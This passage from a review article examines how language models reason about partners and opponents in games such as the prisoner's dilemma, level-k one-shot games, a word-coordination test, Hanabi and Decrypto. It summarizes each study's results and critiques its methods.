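Riemer and colleagues also tested partners that reacted to the model's previous move. In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent played the move that would have beaten it, and in the Battle of the Sexes, the partner copied it. The distilled DeepSeek-R1 had a regret of 0.91 in rock-paper-scissors, barely better than random play, but only 0.05 in the Battle of the Sexes.

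The tasks are not equally hard, so this result may not mean that the models are much better at modeling a partner than an opponent. If a model always chooses its favorite option, a partner that copies it will soon choose that option too, and the model will earn 10 points per round without having to detect the copying. GPT-4 lost points by repeating its favorite option against an alternating partner, but doing so is the best possible policy against a copying one. In rock-paper-scissors, no fixed choice works, because the opponent beats any move that the model repeats.

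### Estimating reasoning depth from choices

In a repeated game, a model can do well by learning patterns from earlier rounds. Jia, Yuan and colleagues, in *LLM Strategic Reasoning*, removed that history by using one-shot games. Each model saw a payoff table and chose once, and the researchers repeated this 30 times per game. They then estimated how many steps of reasoning about the other player best explained the choices.

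The estimate relies on an imagined population of players at different levels. A level-0 player chooses at random. A level-1 player expects the other to be at level 0, and a level-2 player expects a mixture of levels 0 and 1. In general, a level-*k* player expects a mixture of all the lower levels and works out the expected payoff *U* of each action from that belief. The player then chooses action *a* with probability

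P(*a*) = exp(γ*k* *U*ₐ) / sum of exp(γ*k* *U*) over all actions

A larger γ makes the player choose the better action more reliably. The share of players at level *k* follows a Poisson distribution with mean τ:

share at level *k* = τᵏ e^(−τ) / *k*!

Jia and colleagues search for the values of τ and γ that make the 30 observed choices most likely. They report τ as the model's average reasoning depth. These are the estimates for six of the models in the basic version of each type of game:

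| Model | Competitive | Cooperation | Mixed-motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 4.74 | 2.80 | 0.14 |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 1.31 | 3.55 | 3.35 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.08 | 3.55 | 2.72 |
| QwQ-32B | 3.60 | 2.40 | 2.56 |
| GPT-4o | 1.54 | 0.60 | 1.67 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.13 | 3.39 | 1.33 |

The table shows no general advantage for competition. Nine of the 16 models had a higher estimate in the cooperation game and seven in the competitive one. *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, also includes six models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. All six had higher estimates in the cooperation game, which makes the count 15 of 22. The comparison is imperfect because the competitive game is only roughly zero-sum (in one cell of the printed example, the players receive 0 and 5) and players in the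 cooperation game can receive different scores.

Gemini 2.0's estimate also changed a lot when only the size of the payoffs changed, going from 2.49 to 1.61 to 0.07 across three cooperation games. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini have identical estimates in all three games, so values like 3.55 are probably ceilings that the method returns when a model makes the same choice every time.

A high estimate doesn't always mean what its name suggests. The printed cooperation game works like this:

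| | Other: first option | Other: second option |
|---|---|---|
| **Model: first option** | 8, 8 | 0, 7 |
| **Model: second option** | 7, 0 | 5, 5 |

A level-1 player expects the other player to choose each option half the time. The first option is then worth 4 points on average and the second 6, so a level-1 player prefers the second. Higher-level players expect the other player to choose the second option more often than that, and they prefer it too. By these formulas, a model that always chooses the safe second option gets a high depth estimate, while a model that always chooses the first, trying for 8 points each, gets an estimate no higher than a random player's.

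Jia and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-R1 did well in cooperation games because its training favored mutual benefit, but the formulas point to consistent caution instead. The prisoner's dilemma has the same feature. Every level above 0 prefers to defect, so a model could get a high estimate by defecting out of habit, without any belief about the other player.

The models' written reasoning gives more direct evidence of such habits. Nearly every reasoning trace that the researchers extracted from o1 included a plan to use minimax, which means choosing the action whose worst possible outcome is best. o1 sometimes assumed that the other player was trying to minimize o1's payoff, even where that would also have hurt the other player. o3-mini more often predicted the other player's move and responded to it. DeepSeek-R1 usually assumed that the other player would pursue its own payoff.

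So the model with the highest estimate in the competitive game mostly applied one rule to every game. The rule suits a zero-sum game because the opponent there does gain from the model's losses. Applying it requires a view of what opponents generally want, but no estimate of what a particular opponent will do.

Jia and colleagues attribute o1's weak mixed-motive results to excessive caution. But in their example of a prisoner's dilemma, the cautious choice is to defect, and defecting consistently should have produced a high estimate instead of 0.14.

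A prompt can easily change which type of game a model seems better at. In the earlier version of the study, asking Claude 3 Opus to reason step by step raised its competitive estimate from 1.13 to 4.26 and lowered its cooperation estimate from 3.39 to 0.27. In the published reasoning from the competitive game, the model compares worst cases, as o1 did, so the prompt may simply have led it to adopt the same rule.

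### Defecting when unsure

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, tracked a model's beliefs about its opponent while it reasoned. The model, which has 14 billion parameters and was distilled from DeepSeek-R1, played 250 games of the prisoner's dilemma, 50 against each of five programs. Each game lasted 30 rounds, and the model saw the ten most recent ones. One program always cooperated, one always defected, one chose at random, and one played tit-for-tat. The fifth played grim trigger, which cooperates until the opponent defects once and then defects forever.

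The researchers split the model's reasoning in each round into sentences. After each sentence, they interrupted the model with two multiple-choice questions, one about which kind of opponent it faced and one about what it would do. They recorded the probability that the model gave to each answer. The table compares these readings before the reasoning began and after it ended:

| Opponent | Correct identification: before | Correct identification: after | Probability of the best action: before | Probability of the best action: after |
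|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2% | 88% | 27% | 83% |
| Always defects | 91% | 96% | 34% | 94% |
| Random | 0% | 26% | 32% | 87% |
| Grim trigger | 10% | 21% | 41% | 88% |
| Tit-for-tat | 49% | 51% | 71% | 35% |

The model identified the random program only slightly more often than the 20 percent expected from guessing among five possible answers, yet it gave the best action a probability of 87 percent. When it couldn't tell whom it was facing, it tended to defect, which happens to be the best reply to a random opponent. The result against grim trigger also makes the model look better than it is. Once the model has defected, the program never cooperates again, so defecting is the best action from then on, and the model gets credit for choosing it even though its own defection ended the cooperation.

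The habit loses the most points against tit-for-tat. In this version, mutual cooperation earns each player 3 points per round and mutual defection earns 1, while defecting against a cooperator earns 5. According to the prompt, each round had a 70 percent chance of being followed by another. Cooperating throughout therefore earns an expected 3 / 0.3 = 10 points, and defecting throughout earns 5 + 0.7 / 0.3, or about 7.3. Tirapongprasert and colleagues found that the model usually cooperated when it identified tit-for-tat correctly. Identification mattered most in cases like this, where cooperation was the best reply.

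Reasoning made the model play worse against tit-for-tat. In 94.6 percent of the rounds where it ended up misidentifying its opponent, it had identified the opponent correctly earlier in the same reasoning trace. That figure may overstate how firmly the model held the earlier belief, because the readings of its belief fluctuated from sentence to sentence and the right answer could have been ahead only briefly.

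The record of play also made tit-for-tat harder to identify. When the model defects, tit-for-tat defects in return, and if this continues, the last ten rounds contain only mutual defection. At that point nobody could tell tit-for-tat from a program that always defects. The model could have told them apart by cooperating for a round and watching the reply, but it defected too readily to get that evidence. The average probability it gave to tit-for-tat fell from 0.56 in the first ten rounds to 0.43 in the last ten.

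Tirapongprasert and colleagues also decoded words from the model's internal activity and often found words related to exploitation that were absent from its written reasoning. These words were more common against the program that always cooperated than against the one that always defected. That could reflect a fear of being exploited or an interest in exploiting the other player, and the words alone don't show which.

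The experiment tested only one fairly small model, and current frontier models may behave differently. Still, it is a clear example of good competitive play without good opponent modeling. A model with this habit would do well against any set of opponents where defection is usually right, and its average payoff would not show how often it had misidentified them. To rule out such a habit, a researcher needs to test the model against opponents that require different replies and check that its reply changes with the opponent.

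### Choosing the same word

A coordination test from Google applies this idea to partners. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) asked two copies of a model to pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. The obvious way to succeed is to find a Schelling point, an option each player chooses because each expects the other to find it the natural choice.

In one scenario, one copy plays a tailor and the other a surgeon, and the words are *bicycle*, *scalpel*, *fabric* and *stitches*. The researchers change only what the players know about each other:

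- If each knows the other's profession, the expected choice is *stitches*, which relates to both.
- If the tailor knows about the surgeon but the surgeon doesn't know about the tailor, the expected choice is *scalpel*. The surgeon has no reason to think of tailoring, and the tailor should allow for that.
- If neither knows the other's profession, the expected choice is *bicycle*, which relates to neither.

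A player who always picks the word closest to its own profession will fail in most cases, because the best word changes while the list stays the same. Always picking the shared word works only when both players know both professions. Rocca and colleagues ran 10 such scenarios with three prompts on each of 14 models, for 1,260 games.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the only frontier model tested, agreed on the expected word in nearly all games in which at least one player knew the other's profession. When neither did, it struggled unless the prompt told it to think about what the other player knew. Most of the other models agreed on the expected word in roughly 20 to 30 percent of games when only one player knew the other's profession. When neither knew, they agreed on it in 10 to 30 percent of games with the more explicit prompt and almost never with the other prompts. Two players choosing at random would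 agree on the expected word in about 6 percent of games.

When only one player knew the other's profession, that player caused most of the failures. The tailor in the example would choose *fabric* or *stitches*, as if the surgeon also knew about the tailor. When neither player knew, at least one usually chose the word closest to its own profession. In many other failed games, the players' written reasoning was correct about what each of them knew, but they still chose different words. GPT-4 similarly failed to act on its predictions in the Battle of the Sexes.

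Gemini's lead warrants caution because Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the scenarios and judged the quality of the models' reasoning, although it did not decide whether two words matched. The expected words also reflect the researchers' judgment. If two players knew each other's professions and both chose *scalpel*, they would have won the game, but Rocca and colleagues would not have counted this as the expected result.

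The test has no competitive version, so it can't show whether the weaker models would have tracked a rival's knowledge better. It does show that their difficulty with partners goes beyond a reluctance to cooperate, since both players had the same goal. Copies of one model probably also share many word associations, which should have made it easier for them to agree.

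## Hanabi: modeling partners who share the goal

Hanabi is a card game for two to five players, who all receive the same payoff. Researchers often use it to study partner modeling. Players have to work out the reasons for each other's moves over dozens of turns, whereas trying to choose the same word as a partner takes a single guess about what the partner will choose.

The deck has 50 cards in five colors. Each color has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and a single 5. The team builds one stack per color, in order from 1 to 5, and scores a point for each card it adds, up to 25. Players hold their cards facing outward, so each player sees everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player gives a hint, plays a card or discards one. To give a hint, the player names a color or a number and points out all of a teammate's matching cards. Each hint uses one of the team's eight hint tokens,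 and discarding a card restores one. The team loses one of its three lives when a player plays a card that doesn't fit, and under the published rules a team that loses all three scores zero.

Suppose Ann and Ben haven't started the red stack, and the yellow stack has reached 2. Ben holds a red 1, which he could play, and a yellow 1, which is now useless. None of his other cards is red or a 1. Ann points at the red 1 and says "red".

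The hint itself tells Ben only that his card is red. If he can see no other red cards, it could be any of the ten in the deck, and only three of those are 1s, so playing it on that information alone would fail 70 percent of the time. But Ann chose to use a token on this card, so Ben can infer that she wants him to play it and that it must be a 1. He may also conclude that she named the color instead of the number because he holds another 1 that is no longer playable.

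Ann has to predict this reading before she gives the hint. If Ben's red card were a 5 that she wanted him to keep, he would probably still take "red" as a request to play it, and the team would lose a life and its only red 5. Her choice of hint therefore depends on a second-order belief about what Ben will think she meant. The example follows one in *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019), which proposed the game as a test for AI.

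Bard and colleagues also describe a more advanced move, the finesse. Suppose a third player, Cara, plays after Ben and holds a red 2, and the white stack is at 1. Ann hints to Cara that Cara has a 2. Cara will probably take it for the white 2 and try to play it, which would fail because the red stack is still empty. Ben foresees this mistake, and the best explanation for Ann's hint is that he holds the red 1, so he plays his newest card before Cara's turn. The one hint gets two cards played, but only if Ben works out what Cara will believe about Ann's intentions.

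A Hanabi hint resembles the helpful pointing gesture that Hare and Tomasello's chimpanzees failed to use. A team can give at most 29 hints in a game, but it wants to play 25 cards that each have both a color and a number, so players have to infer why a teammate gave a particular hint.

### Good scores from a shared code

A Hanabi team can score well without any player inferring another's reasons. HatBot, one of the programs that Bard and colleagues describe, treats each hint as a coded number. If the possible recommendations, such as "play your first card", are numbered from 0 to 7, the giver works out a recommendation for each teammate, adds the numbers and takes the remainder after dividing by 8. If the recommendations for Ben, Cara and Dan are 3, 5 and 1, the sum is 9 and the remainder is 1, so the giver picks a hint that stands for 1. Ben can see Cara's and Dan's cards, so he can work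 out their recommendations, 5 and 1. He subtracts their total, 6, from the hint's 1 and gets −5, then adds 8 to get 3, his own recommendation.

WTFWThat, a program with a similar code, averaged 24.89 points out of 25 in five-player games, but the code is useless to a teammate who doesn't know it.

Programs that learn through self-play develop private codes too. Bard and colleagues tested ten separately trained versions of one learning program. In two-player games, each version averaged at least 20 points with a copy of itself, but scores fell sharply when it played with a different version, in some cases to almost zero. One version named a color to tell its partner that the fourth card was safe to discard, while another used colors to say which card to play. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) reports that newer specialist methods, designed for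 unfamiliar partners, score above 24.

### Language models as teammates

The largest test of language models at Hanabi is by Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*. They tested 17 models, all from 2025 or earlier, in teams of two to five with the same model in every seat. Each team size played ten games per prompt. There were three set-ups:

- *Watson* gives the model the visible cards, the stacks, the discards and what each player has directly learned from hints.
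- *Sherlock* adds a list of what each card could still be, which the game software works out. It also gives strategy advice and asks the model to calculate probabilities.
- *Mycroft* takes the software's deductions away. The model has to work out for itself what every teammate knows, and it keeps notes that it sees again on its next turn.

Models trained to reason at length before answering generally averaged more than 13 points out of 25, while the others generally averaged less than 10. The best models averaged around 15 overall and did better in some settings. Grok-3-mini, for example, reached 18.0 with three players under the Sherlock prompt. Ramesh and colleagues say expert humans score above 20. They also collected 80,699 games that people had logged on the website BoardGameGeek, and the best models scored at about the 25th percentile.

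These scores are somewhat generous because teams that lost all their lives kept their points. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) analyzed 425 two-player games between people and found an average score of 20.3 when failed teams kept their points and 18.5 when they scored zero. Grok-3-mini rarely lost lives, so the stricter rule would probably lower its score only slightly. Gemini 2.5 Pro took risks until it had one life left and sometimes lost that one too.

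Extra information didn't always help. Ramesh and colleagues had Grok-3-mini play one five-player deal ten times with each of several prompts. It averaged 14.5 with a prompt from the earlier benchmark SPIN-Bench, which lists what each card could be, and 15.4 without the list. The Sherlock prompt, which includes the list and also tells the model to calculate with it, raised the average to 16.1. Ramesh and colleagues conclude that the model didn't make good use of the deductions when it was only given them. The 0.9-point difference between the first two prompts could also be chance, since the comparison used one model and one deal. Even if the difference is real, it is weak evidence about partner modeling, because the list covers what a card could be, not why a teammate gave a hint about it.

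The published Watson and Sherlock prompts also leave out the order of earlier moves. Ben could learn from such a prompt that he holds a red card, but not that Ann pointed it out a moment ago. People seem to rely on this timing. Fukushima and colleagues found that the timing of hints helped predict which card a person would play, and that people were less likely to choose a card the longer ago its last hint was. A model without this information has less chance to infer a partner's reasons, so its score may understate its ability to infer them.

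o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro each scored about 3.7 points lower in the Mycroft set-up than in Sherlock, while Grok-3-mini scored 2.1 lower and o3 scored 1.2 lower. Ramesh and colleagues had o4-mini rate the models' notes against the software's record for five deals. It gave Grok-3-mini's notes 0.46 overall and its own 0.25, so it didn't favor its own notes. The notes have to record other players' beliefs, such as what Cara knows about her hand, but most of this is bookkeeping that follows mechanically from the hints she has received and from how her cards moved when she played one.

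### Teams of different models

Ramesh and colleagues also put one Grok-3-mini player on teams otherwise made up of o4-mini. With the Mycroft set-up, teams of only Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9 and teams of only o4-mini averaged 11.3. The mixed teams scored in between. Even when Grok-3-mini took only a fifth of the turns, the score rose by about 1.7 points.

The specialist programs, by contrast, had scored very poorly with unfamiliar partners. The two language models may have learned the same human conventions from their training text, adapted to each other during play, or made little use of conventions at all. If players mostly play cards they know to be safe, it matters little who gave the hints, and one player who tracks cards better will improve any team. The scores don't show which explanation is right, and the test covers only one pair of models.

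### Reading a hint and predicting how it will be read

When a hint goes wrong, the score doesn't show whether the receiver misread it or the giver misjudged how the receiver would read it. To try to find out, Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) ran five-player games with 14 models in *LLM-HANABI*. Whenever a model gave a hint, it wrote down its reason and how it expected the receiver to understand the hint. The receiver wrote down why it thought it had received the hint.

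Another language model then compared these statements. The first-order score measures how well the receiver's interpretation matches the giver's reason. The second-order score measures how well the giver's prediction matches the receiver's interpretation. All the figures here, including the game scores, are out of 100:

| Model | Interpreting a hint (first-order) | Predicting the interpretation (second-order) | Game score |
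|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.1 | 68.3 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.8 | 72.5 | 28.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.7 | 69.8 | 7.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 72.6 | 54.5 | 19.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0 | 20.7 | 3.5 |

DeepSeek-R1's game score of 30 corresponds to 7.5 points out of 25. Ramesh and colleagues report 14.2 for the same model, but in two-player games. The rules in Liang and colleagues' prompt also give each of five players five cards instead of the standard four, so the two studies' scores aren't comparable.

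Across the 14 models, the correlation with game score was 0.76 for interpreting hints and 0.58 for predicting how a partner would interpret them. Liang and colleagues conclude that developers should prioritize first-order theory of mind. With only 14 models, however, the usual 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 0.9 for the first correlation and from about 0.1 to 0.85 for the second, so the difference between them may be chance. More capable models may also be better at both the two theory-of-mind tasks and the game without one causing the other. Llama 3.3 70B predicted interpretations slightly better than DeepSeek-R1 did, yet its game score was less than a quarter as high.

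The scores also depend heavily on the judge. Liang and colleagues don't name the model they used as the judge, and they acknowledge that it may be biased. A vague reason such as "to help you play a useful card" is easy to match, and copies of one model may word things alike. The judge could be tested on statements from unrelated hints, but Liang and colleagues report no such baseline. If those statements also scored 60 or 70, the reported scores would mean little.

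Second-order scores were lower than first-order scores for all 14 models, by 19 points for DeepSeek-R1. This is odd because a giver could assume the receiver will understand its reason perfectly and repeat that reason as its prediction. The judge would then compare nearly the same two statements for both scores, so the scores should be close. The models may have expected misunderstandings that didn't happen. Or they may have described what the receiver would do instead of what it would think, which a judge could mark down even if the prediction was sensible.

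### Telling the causes of failure apart

Some of the mistakes Ramesh and colleagues describe are unrelated to partner modeling. One model played a green 5 on a stack that had only reached 2, reasoning that this would add three points. Most models without extended reasoning also had trouble with probability. Their scores usually fell under the Sherlock prompt, by an average of 4.1 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 3.9 for Grok-3. Ramesh and colleagues report that instructions to calculate probabilities often confused these models.

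In one answer, before it was fine-tuned on Hanabi data, the small model Qwen3-4B clearly failed to model its partner. It identified a playable yellow 1 in its teammate's hand but judged a hint redundant, because the teammate would already know about the card from looking at their own hand. It had attributed its own view of the cards to its partner. It also got the rules wrong in the same answer, claiming that nobody could play a card until a stack had been started.

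Asking a model to think about intentions doesn't reliably help. Ramesh and colleagues had several instances of Grok-3-mini advise on each move and assigned one to infer teammates' intentions from earlier moves. Scores in two-player games became erratic, with one game reaching 23 points and a few ending below 10, so they dropped that adviser there.

All of these errors lower the same score. Errors in card tracking and probability would also hurt a model in a competitive card game such as poker. A low Hanabi score is therefore poor evidence that a model is worse at tracking partners than at tracking rivals.

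Fukushima and colleagues propose a measure that removes much of this ambiguity. For every card a player plays, they calculate the exact probability of failure given the visible cards and the literal content of the hints. In the opening example, Ben's red card had a failure probability of 70 percent. They then compare the average with what happened:

convention gap = average literal failure probability − actual failure rate

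In games between people, the cards played had an average failure probability of 31.4 percent based on the literal content of the hints, but only 5.3 percent of them failed, a gap of about 26 percentage points. If the partner's choice of hints conveys nothing beyond their literal content, this gap should be zero over many games, however well or badly the player handles probabilities. For pairs of simple rule-based programs, the gap was −0.6 points, mainly because about 82 percent of their plays were certain to succeed.

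People's results also depended on who was giving the hints. Fukushima and colleagues studied games in which people played with one of three programs. Based on the literal content of the hints, the cards people chose to play were about equally risky with all three, with a 38 to 41 percent chance of failing. But only 14 percent of plays failed with Full and 18 percent with Intentional, two programs that choose hints by the action they want the person to take. With Outer, which doesn't reason about intent, 34 percent failed, even though its hints ruled out slightly more possibilities across the whole hand. People probably read Outer's hints as requests to play a card when they were often just information.

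Specialist agents trained with Off-Belief Learning show how much players can gain by reading more into a partner's moves. The lowest level treats earlier moves as random, so it takes hints almost literally. Each higher level assumes that earlier moves came from a player one level below. The gap was 1.6 points at the first level and rose to 12.4, 16.9, 19.9 and 21.7 at the next four. Each step added less than the one before, much as in de Weerd and colleagues' simulations of higher-order theory of mind.

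A positive gap doesn't prove that the player inferred anything. A program that simply plays whichever card its partner points at reached a gap of 15.5 points with a partner that hints at playable cards. A positive gap means that the partner's choices carried extra information, but the player may be using a fixed rule to benefit from it. Fukushima and colleagues didn't test language models, but Ramesh and colleagues have released records of 1,520 games between models, which would be a natural place to start.

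### Newer models and missing conventions

Hayler and colleagues tested more recent models on a small version of Hanabi with three colors, three numbers, three hint tokens and one life. Most failures came from mismatched assumptions about conventions. Often the player receiving a hint assumed that the giver had followed the "Good Touch Principle" when it had not. Under this convention, common among experienced players, hints should point only at cards the team will eventually play. Each player may have reasoned sensibly about a partner who shared its assumptions.

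Hayler and colleagues isolated this problem in a much simpler game. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, which a wall hides from Bob, and Bob has to guess the animal. The pair gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can turn a light on or leave it off without losing points, or she can give up 5 points to remove the wall. Either player can also opt out for a small reward. If both knew that "on" meant cat, they could earn 10 points every time. Without an agreed code, Bob learns nothing from the light, and guessing earns zero on average. Alice should therefore remove the wall, which guarantees the pair a total of 5 points.

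In one game, Gemini 3 Pro as Alice noted that there was no real reason to prefer either code, then decided that "on" usually means cat, while GPT-5.2 as Bob decided that "on" naturally means dog. Paired with copies of themselves, GPT-5.2 averaged 4.5 points and Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −0.75. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually chose to remove the wall.

Telling a model that its partner was a copy of itself made its performance worse. GPT-5.2's rate of removing the wall fell from about 75 percent to about 5 percent, and in the remaining cases it switched the light on whichever animal it saw. It seems to have relied on a shared understanding that didn't exist. Hayler and colleagues note that the game can't fully distinguish weak theory of mind from a failure to notice that no convention exists.

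More capable models don't consistently do better. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the wall more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than the older GPT-5.2.

A short instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions fixed the problem in this game, and both GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast then earned exactly 5 points every time. This could be a case of elicitation, although the instruction nearly gives away the solution. The instruction also made the models too cautious. In a ten-round version with similar payoffs, partners have time to establish a code, and Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 out of 100 points without the instruction. With it, the model kept giving up points to reveal the answer and scored 50.

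## Decrypto: a partner and an opponent in the same game

In the board game Decrypto, both a partner and an opponent hear each hint, unlike in Hanabi, where only teammates do. The player giving the hint therefore has to predict how both will understand it. Lupu, Willi and Foerster (2025), in *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind*, turned a three-player version of the game into a test for language models.

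Alice (the encoder) and Bob (the decoder) share four numbered keywords that Eve (the interceptor) doesn't know. Each turn, Alice draws a secret code of three different digits from 1 to 4 and gives a public hint for the keyword behind each digit. Bob and Eve then guess the code separately. A wrong guess by Bob counts as a miscommunication, and a right guess by Eve counts as an interception. All three players then see the true code, so Eve gradually learns which hints go with which digit. Eve wins after two miscommunications or two interceptions. Alice and Bob win if they get through eight turns.

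In one example game, the keywords are 1 *condition*, 2 *task*, 3 *issue* and 4 *device*. On the first turn, Alice hinted at *issue* with "problem", at *condition* with "pristine" and at *device* with "iphone". On the second turn, the code is 3-4-1 and her hints are "github", "xbox" and "shampoo". Bob can work out that programmers report bugs on the website GitHub as "issues", that an Xbox is a device and that shampoo goes with conditioner, so he guesses 3-4-1. Eve can only compare the new hints with the old ones. She guesses 2-4-1, presumably because she matches "xbox" with "iphone" and "shampoo" with "pristine" but doesn't connect "github" with "problem", the earlier hint for *issue*.

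### Why the decoder has to think about the interceptor

Bob's task looks purely cooperative, but he can do better by thinking about Eve. Lupu and colleagues show this with a mathematical model in which Alice prefers hints that Bob will understand and Eve won't. Bob's probability for a code *m* is then roughly proportional to

*L*(*m*)^β × (1 − *E*(*m*))^ε

Here *L*(*m*) is how well the hints fit the code when taken literally, and *E*(*m*) is the probability that Eve would guess that code from the hints. The weights β and ε, between 0 and 1, reflect how much a miscommunication or an interception would hurt the team on this turn.

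Suppose two codes fit the hints equally well, both weights are 1, and Eve would guess the first code with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.1. The codes then score 0.5 and 0.9, so Bob should give the second a probability of 64 percent. The second is more likely because Alice would probably have chosen hints that gave less away if the first had been right. Bob's inference relies on a second-order belief about what Alice expects Eve to think, so his success as a partner depends partly on modeling an opponent.

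The weight ε can also drop to zero. If Eve has no interceptions going into the eighth turn, a single one can't cost the team the game, so Alice can be as obvious as she likes. A researcher could check whether a model's hints become more obvious on such turns, which would suggest that it had been taking Eve into account before.

### Ten human games, replayed with models

Lupu and colleagues recorded ten games in which two people played against Llama 3.1 70B as Eve. They then replayed the people's hints with other models in Eve's seat or in Bob's. Each game ends at the second interception or miscommunication, so ten games can contain at most 20 of either. The percentages below follow from the counts and the average length of the games:

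| Player | Interceptions as Eve | Correct guesses as Eve | Miscommunications as Bob | Correct guesses as Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.0 | 24% | 18.7 | 66% |
| Claude 3.7, with extended thinking | 14.0 | 22% | 12.7 | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 10.0 | 15% | 17.3 | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8.3 | 12% | 18.7 | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.3 | 9% | 20.0 | 33% |
| GloVe word program | 9.0 | 14% | 20.0 | 35% |
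| People | not tested | not tested | 11 | 84% |

The counts make the models look better as opponents than as partners. DeepSeek-R1 made three quarters of the possible interceptions, but as Bob it miscommunicated far more often than people did, and only Claude 3.7 came close to the human decoders. Yet every model in the table guessed the code correctly far more often as Bob than as Eve. Chance doesn't explain this gap, since a random guess succeeds about once in 24 tries in either role. But Bob's task is much easier because he sees the keywords, while Eve has to reconstruct them. Neither the counts nor the percentages of correct guesses can therefore show whether models understand partners or opponents better.

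Nobody had people play Eve, so there is also no human baseline for interception. DeepSeek-R1's 15 interceptions might be more or fewer than a person would have made.

The sample is small enough for chance to matter. Llama 3.1 70B made 12 interceptions in the original games but averaged 8.3 when it replayed the same hints. The replays may also have put the models at a disadvantage as decoders. A model that replaced Bob got hints that a human encoder had written for a particular person, and the encoder could adjust to how that person had understood earlier hints.

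Interception may not require much theory of mind either. The GloVe program represents each word as a list of numbers based on which words tend to appear with it. As Eve, it averages the numbers for the earlier hints under each digit and finds the best overall match with the new hints. It has no representation of what Alice knows or wants, yet it made slightly more interceptions than Llama 3.1 70B. DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 did much better than the program, but possibly by recognizing more connections between words.

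When the same program played Bob with a human encoder, it lost every game through miscommunication. Two copies of it never miscommunicate, because Alice only gives hints that are closest to the right keyword by the measure Bob uses. Miscommunication occurs when the partners' associations differ. For example, "oil" is the 50th closest word to *fire* in GloVe, but it isn't among the closest thousand in Word2Vec, a similar program built from other texts. The Hanabi programs with private codes failed with unfamiliar partners for much the same reason.

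Training on theory-of-mind stories didn't help. ExploreToM-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that other researchers had trained on such stories, made 4.0 interceptions, fewer than the original model's 6.3, and miscommunicated 20 times.

### Hints that are too easy

When models played all three roles, Eve won the great majority of games. Lupu and colleagues conclude that models are much weaker at giving hints than at intercepting them. The human teams won 20 percent of the replayed games against DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7, the two strongest interceptors, so the rules alone don't explain Eve's success.

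The encoder often keeps giving near-synonyms. In one game, Llama 3.1 8B had already hinted at *house* with "dwelling", "abode", "mansion" and "residence". Eve had one interception and needed one more to win, but the model's next hint was "shelter". It had checked that the word was new, but its written reasoning included nothing about whether Eve could see the pattern.

The instructions may have encouraged this, because they included a worked example in which the encoder hints at *hat* with "cap" and at *fire* with "flame". But the people in the study read the same instructions and did better against Eve. Lupu and colleagues tried 625 combinations of prompts with the two Llama models and found that model size affected game length more than the wording did.

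This weakness counts against the idea that models are better at modeling opponents. An encoder who thinks only about Bob will give hints so obvious that Eve can read them too, while one who thinks hard about Eve should sometimes be too obscure for Bob. Models mostly gave hints that were too obvious. The lack of practice against opponents in ordinary assistant training might contribute to this, but the experiment didn't test the cause.

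Miscommunications also happened, even between copies of the same model. With the keywords *mother* and *cell*, one copy of Llama 3.1 8B gave the hint "biology" for *cell*, but the other copy took it to mean *mother*. Some errors were unrelated to modeling another player. As Eve, the same model once matched all three hints to the right digits, 4-2-1, but then answered 1-2-4.

### Predicting the interceptor's guess

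Lupu and colleagues tested the encoder's view of Eve directly by asking Alice, the encoder, what Eve would guess after seeing her hints. They call this perspective taking. Every model except Llama 3.1 70B predicted an interception on nearly every turn, but Eve intercepted on about 52 percent of turns.

Lupu and colleagues see two failures here. The models seemed to assume that Eve knew the keywords. They also should have chosen different hints if they really expected her to guess the code.

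The question asked for a single guess, which weakens the first inference. Suppose Eve guesses the true code with probability 0.52 and spreads the rest over the other 23 codes. The true code is then her most likely guess, so a model that knew these probabilities would predict it every time. Llama 3.1 70B predicted interceptions less often, but it was also less accurate than the other models at predicting Eve's guesses. Asking for the probability of an interception would avoid this problem, since a good answer would be low on the first turn and rise as Eve sees more hints.

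The models' written reasoning is better evidence of a mistake. On the first turn of one game, Eve had no earlier hints and could only guess at random. But Claude 3.7 listed the four keywords among the things Eve knew, and o1 also wrote as if she could see them. The researchers then added a reminder to the prompt that Eve did not know the keywords. o1 repeated this but still predicted that Eve would get the code right, although she had no way to know which digit belonged to which word. Llama 3.1 70B noted that Eve's guess would probably be random.

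Models make the same mistake with partners, as a small Qwen model did in Hanabi. In the word-matching test by Rocca and colleagues, when only one player knew the other's profession, the models' reasoning in failed games often misstated or ignored what the other player knew, but rarely what the model itself knew. A plausible explanation for the encoder's failure is therefore that it assumes the listener knows what it knows, whether or not the listener is a rival.

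Decrypto could separate the two. Alice could predict the guess of an outsider who has only the old hints. The outsider would be described as Eve in half of the games and as a new teammate who hasn't learned the keywords yet in the other half. The outsider's information would stay the same, and only Alice's reason for caring about the guess would change.

### Beliefs before the keywords are revealed

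Two more tests adapt a classic experiment with children. An experimenter shows a child a candy box, opens it to reveal pencils, then asks what the child thought was inside before it was opened and what another child who hasn't seen inside would think. Young children often answer "pencils" to both questions.

In the Decrypto version, Eve plays the child. From the second turn on, the researchers put three separate questions to the model:

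- What are the four keywords?
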